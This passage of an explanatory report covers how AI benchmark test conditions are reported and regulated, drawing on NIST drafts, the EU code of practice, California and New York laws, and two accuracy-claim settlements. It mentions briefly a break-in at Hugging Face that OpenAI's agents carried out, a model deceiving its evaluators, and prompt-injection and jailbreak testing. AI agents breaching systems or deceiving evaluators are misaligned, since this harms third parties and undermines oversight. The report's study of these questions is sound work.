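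Elicitation can also inflate a score. If testers try many prompts on the same questions and report the best result, part of the gain will be luck. The network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three sets. Testers use two to five questions to explore, 70% to 80% to tune the setup, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. This prevents the inflation but makes the final score less precise, because a benchmark with 100 questions would leave only 20 to 30 for it. With 25 questions and a score near 50%, the 95% margin is about 20 percentage points either way. The guide calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and a small benchmark may need a different split.

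The guide does not cover agent tests, safeguard tests, propensity tests, studies of how much AI helps people, or the interpretation of results. These omissions include most of the cases where test conditions have the largest known effects, such as repeated prompt injection and Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The network says that many of its practices also apply to agents, and refers readers to other sources, including a NIST draft, for the rest.

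NIST announced the draft of NIST AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers language models and agents, and its three parts deal with choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff, but also invited comments from people who use test reports when buying or installing AI systems. It was still a draft when the international network cited it in July. According to Princeton University, the draft focuses on capabilities, although NIST says many of the practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness.

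A second NIST draft, AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes a four-stage method that an organisation can use to build a custom assessment of a system it will use (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). The organisation sets its objectives, then assembles a series of "events" and "tools" that produce data on whatever it wants to measure. A hospital and a bank could use the method to build different tests of the same assistant. Each would probably learn more about its own use than it would from a public benchmark, but the two results would be hard to compare. The draft is a method for designing tests, so it doesn't replace a list of test conditions to publish. The comment period ended on 6 October 2026.

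On 24 November, NIST published another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term the US government now uses, and uplift is how much an AI system improves what a person can do. Uplift figures depend on the participants as well as the model, since a novice and a trained chemist may gain very different amounts from the same answers. Guidance on uplift would therefore cover who uses the model, a test condition that a benchmark without human participants can't vary.

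None of these documents requires anyone to publish anything or to repeat a test when use changes. A regulator or court could still use them to judge what a careful company would have done. California's law on advanced models gives them a more direct role by requiring large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards.

### The EU code and the duties behind it

The European Union has the strongest wording on matching test conditions to actual use. Article 55 of its AI Act applies to companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models. These companies must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The Act doesn't specify the number of attempts, the token budget or the harness.

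Much of the detail is in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts wrote. The Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with the Act. A company that declines to sign it, as Meta did, must show compliance in another way. For companies that do sign, the code states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

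The Act's duties took effect for new general-purpose models on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Under the code's introductory principles, companies should consider, "as reasonably foreseeable", the system architecture, the software into which others may integrate the model, and "the computing resources available at inference time" (when people use the model), because a model's effects also depend on these. They include the harness and the token budget, two of the conditions that can change a score most.

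Appendix 3.2 applies the principle to elicitation. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use methods that are at least state-of-the-art and that minimise the risk of underestimating the model or being deceived by it. These methods must match both the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use context. Examples include adjusting the computing budget, rate limits, harness and tools, and retraining the model for the test.

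A company will often need to test at least two configurations, one for a well-funded attacker and one for an ordinary customer. The institute also compared what eight developers had reported about their elicitation. The practices it recorded included flexible token limits in cyber tests and pass@5 results in some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

The code also requires tests to have external validity, meaning that their results carry over to conditions outside the test. The gap between s(m, c_test) and s(m, c_use) must therefore be small, and a company can't show that it is without describing both sets of conditions. METR's (2025) example safety framework, which is based partly on the code, adds "appropriate safety margins". A fixed margin would be unreliable for rare failures, because forecasts of them can be too high or too low.

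Signatories must keep their assessments current. They run lighter tests at trigger points they define in advance, for example by "user access, inference compute, and/or affordances", where affordances include the tools a model can use. They must also review their safety framework at least every 12 months, taking into account how they expect people to use their models over the next year. Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its report on a model if it has reason to believe that its case for releasing the model no longer holds. A material change in the model's tools, inference budget or use can be such a reason. For its most capable models, the signatory must generally send an updated report at least every six months.

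Goemans and colleagues describe changes that happen after release, and these duties deal with them better than a single test before release could. But the duties depend largely on the company noticing that something has changed, and it may not know what harnesses its customers have built.

Before placing a model on the market, signatories must give the European AI Office, part of the Commission, a Safety and Security Model Report on how they identified, analysed and reduced systemic risks, according to the law firm BCLP. Measure 7.2 requires the report to justify the company's conclusion that the risks are acceptable, and to list foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For instance, a company might have to state that its conclusion assumes a certain classifier stays on.

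The code also calls for independent outside testers, unless the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe or the company has tried and failed to find a qualified tester. The AI Office can request information and evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Most of this detail goes only to the regulator. Signatories have to publish only a summary of a model report, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The chapter also covers models, not the products other companies build with them. A business choosing an AI assistant may therefore learn little about test conditions from disclosures under the code, even if the model's developer follows it.

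A separate part of the AI Act will give some business customers more information. Under Article 13, the instructions for a "high-risk" system, such as one used in hiring, must state its level of accuracy and "any known and foreseeable circumstances that may have an impact" on that accuracy. This binding rule comes close to requiring that accuracy figures be reported with the conditions they depend on. However, the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest, and many products that use general-purpose models won't count as high-risk.

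### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those companies must publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. They must also publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The report must include "summaries" of their risk assessments, the results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

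The law doesn't expressly require a summary to report the number of attempts, the budget, the harness or the state of the safeguards, so a summary can leave out nearly every test condition. The law also doesn't require tests to match expected use, but the transparency report must list the model's intended uses. Readers could compare that list with what the company says about its tests and ask about any use the tests don't seem to cover.

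A change in use alone may not trigger a new report. Each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. If customers start running an unchanged model for days instead of minutes, or connect it to many more tools, the company could reasonably say it has not modified the model. It must review the framework at least once a year, but that review might not involve repeating any tests.

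SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models, normally every three months. The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out from an internal configuration, shows why these summaries are useful.

The law's most flexible provision bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a developer's models. Suppose a company published a success rate of 0% for a dangerous task but knew the rate was 30% with a budget many customers could afford. The 0% would be a correct report of the test, but the company might still mislead people by presenting it as evidence of low risk. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so the outcome would probably depend on what the company knew and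 how it worded the claim. Only the state attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was much more specific about testing than the final law. It would have required developers to keep records with "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". Developers would also have had to consider in their tests whether someone could run the model "with increased computational resources" (a larger budget) or combine it with other software (a different harness) in a way that raised the risk.

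Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and the amendments replaced most of the original wording with text modeled on that law. New York's version still differs in some ways. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office could develop the expertise to ask about test conditions, but the public will probably still see mostly summaries.

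The table applies the four questions to the main texts.

| Text | Legal status | Must testers state conditions? | Must tests match use? | Must figures be updated? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's playbook | Recommendation | Asks for six groups of details | Depends on the claim | No duty | No official body |
| International network's guide | Recommendation | Asks for settings, safeguards and scoring | As far as practical | No duty | No official body |
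| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft | Gives advice on reporting | Gives advice on choosing suitable tests | No duty | No official body |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Voluntary draft | Mainly a method for designing tests | Built around the user's objectives | No duty | The organisation using it |
| EU code, safety chapter | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Mainly to the AI Office | Yes, for likely misusers and expected use | Yes, after material changes | AI Office, usually with outside testers |
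| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Summaries only | No express rule | New report for a new or substantially modified model | Attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Similar to California | No express rule | Similar to California | State office and attorney general |

The laws in the table are about catastrophic or systemic risk, so they would rarely help a customer who bought an ordinary product because of an inflated accuracy score. Older consumer protection laws can.

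### Two cases about advertised accuracy

The US company Workado sold a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. It advertised the tool as 98% accurate and said its developers had used a wide range of material to build it, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general content. According to the complaint, the underlying model's training suited it only to academic writing.

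If the FTC was right, the problem was that the tool was tested on one kind of text and used on another. A customer who checked 100 ordinary articles would have expected about two mistakes but got about 47. If half of the articles came from AI, tossing a coin would have produced about 50. Testing the tool on more academic papers would have made its score more precise but no more relevant to those customers.

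The FTC finalized its order against Workado in August 2025. Workado may claim that its detection products are accurate or effective only if the claim isn't misleading and the company has competent and reliable evidence for it when making it. The company must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and send the FTC compliance reports. The order doesn't require Workado to state its test conditions beside every accuracy figure. But the company can hardly support a general accuracy claim without knowing whether its tests covered the kinds of text its customers will check.

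The Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies comes closer to requiring disclosure of test conditions. Pieces sold hospitals an AI product that summarised patients' conditions and treatment, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that the model has made up. In September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced that his investigation had found the company's accuracy figures were likely inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that it had stated its rate accurately.

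Under the settlement, Pieces must either disclose clearly what any accuracy figure it advertises means and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor and keep its marketing consistent with the auditor's findings. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products, along with the products' limitations and risks to patients. These terms last five years, and the settlement included no fine.

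The calculation method matters a great deal for a rate this low. By the 3/n rule, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 independently sampled summaries without a severe hallucination to support the claim with 95% confidence, even if its reviewers missed none. If they caught only half, it would have needed about 600,000. A hospital could not have worked out how many errors to expect from the advertised number alone, because that depends on what counts as severe and on whether the 100,000 refers to summaries, sentences or individual facts. If a summary contains 20 facts, one error per 100,000 facts is one per 5,000 summaries.

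Both cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the companies had broken the law, and the orders bind only Workado and Pieces. The cases show that authorities can act against a misleading figure without an AI-specific statute. The same legal theory should also apply when a company advertises an accurate test result for a use it never tested, because the result can still mislead. But a regulator has to notice the claim, investigate it and often commission its own tests, which will be much harder for an expensive agent than for a text detector.

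### Reasons for withholding detail

Some details, such as the exact wording of a successful jailbreak, would help attackers. If a company announced that it closes an account after five suspicious requests, an attacker could stop after four and open another. Most test conditions are less sensitive. A company could write, for example, "at least one success for 57.1% of the attacker's goals within 200 attempts, on a graphical interface, with safeguards on", which is close to what Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6. Customers would learn a lot about the risk from this statement, and it would give attackers almost no help.

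Companies also have a commercial reason for secrecy. They may have spent months building a harness, and competitors could copy its prompts and control logic. This justifies withholding the code, but not the fact that the company used a special harness or the number of tokens it allowed. Companies already publish many such settings when a high score makes them look good. Yet most of the results that Ghosh and colleagues surveyed lacked even a maximum output length, which is rarely commercially sensitive.

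Test leakage is a better reason to keep the tasks themselves private. If questions and answers become public, developers may train on them, even by accident, which would make later scores too high. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI explains why the company held back the data for DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with NIST's AI centre (renamed from CAISI to CAISSI in 2026). Scale has still described the subjects, the number of questions and the results of about 30 models, so readers can tell roughly what the test measures.

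NIST has a similar program for tests that others write. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, researchers can submit datasets and receive the scores of leading models, while developers can submit models for testing on data they never see. NIST applies the same measures and scoring to all models, which allows a fair comparison. Keeping the data hidden protects the questions, but developers can't inspect them and have to trust NIST to find faulty ones.

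The AI Act obliges the AI Office to protect the confidential information it receives, so a company concerned about security or trade secrets can describe its safeguards and harness in much more detail in a confidential report to the Office than it would in public. In the United States, Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide for tests before and after release, including in classified settings. CAISI has also worked with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on evaluating systems without exposing confidential data.

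Confidential tests, like public ones, can use conditions that differ from deployment. Developers often give the US centre models with reduced or no safeguards, so officials also need results for the public product, or at least a clear label showing the test conditions for the results they have.

A regulator's private knowledge also doesn't correct a misleading public figure. If the AI Office knows that a developer measured a 0.1% failure rate only in short chats, that doesn't help a business planning to use the model for long autonomous runs. An independent auditor could help by publicly confirming that the tested configuration matches the product, or by naming the important differences, without revealing how the safeguards work. Pieces can choose a version of this kind of audit under its settlement. The audit's value depends on who pays the auditor and whether the auditor may publish an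 unfavourable finding.

California's rule on redactions seems a reasonable compromise. Developers may remove details from their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Readers can see that something is missing, and an investigator can later check whether the reason was genuine. The rule's weakness is that it applies only to what the law requires companies to publish, so it doesn't make a developer explain why it never mentioned its token budget.
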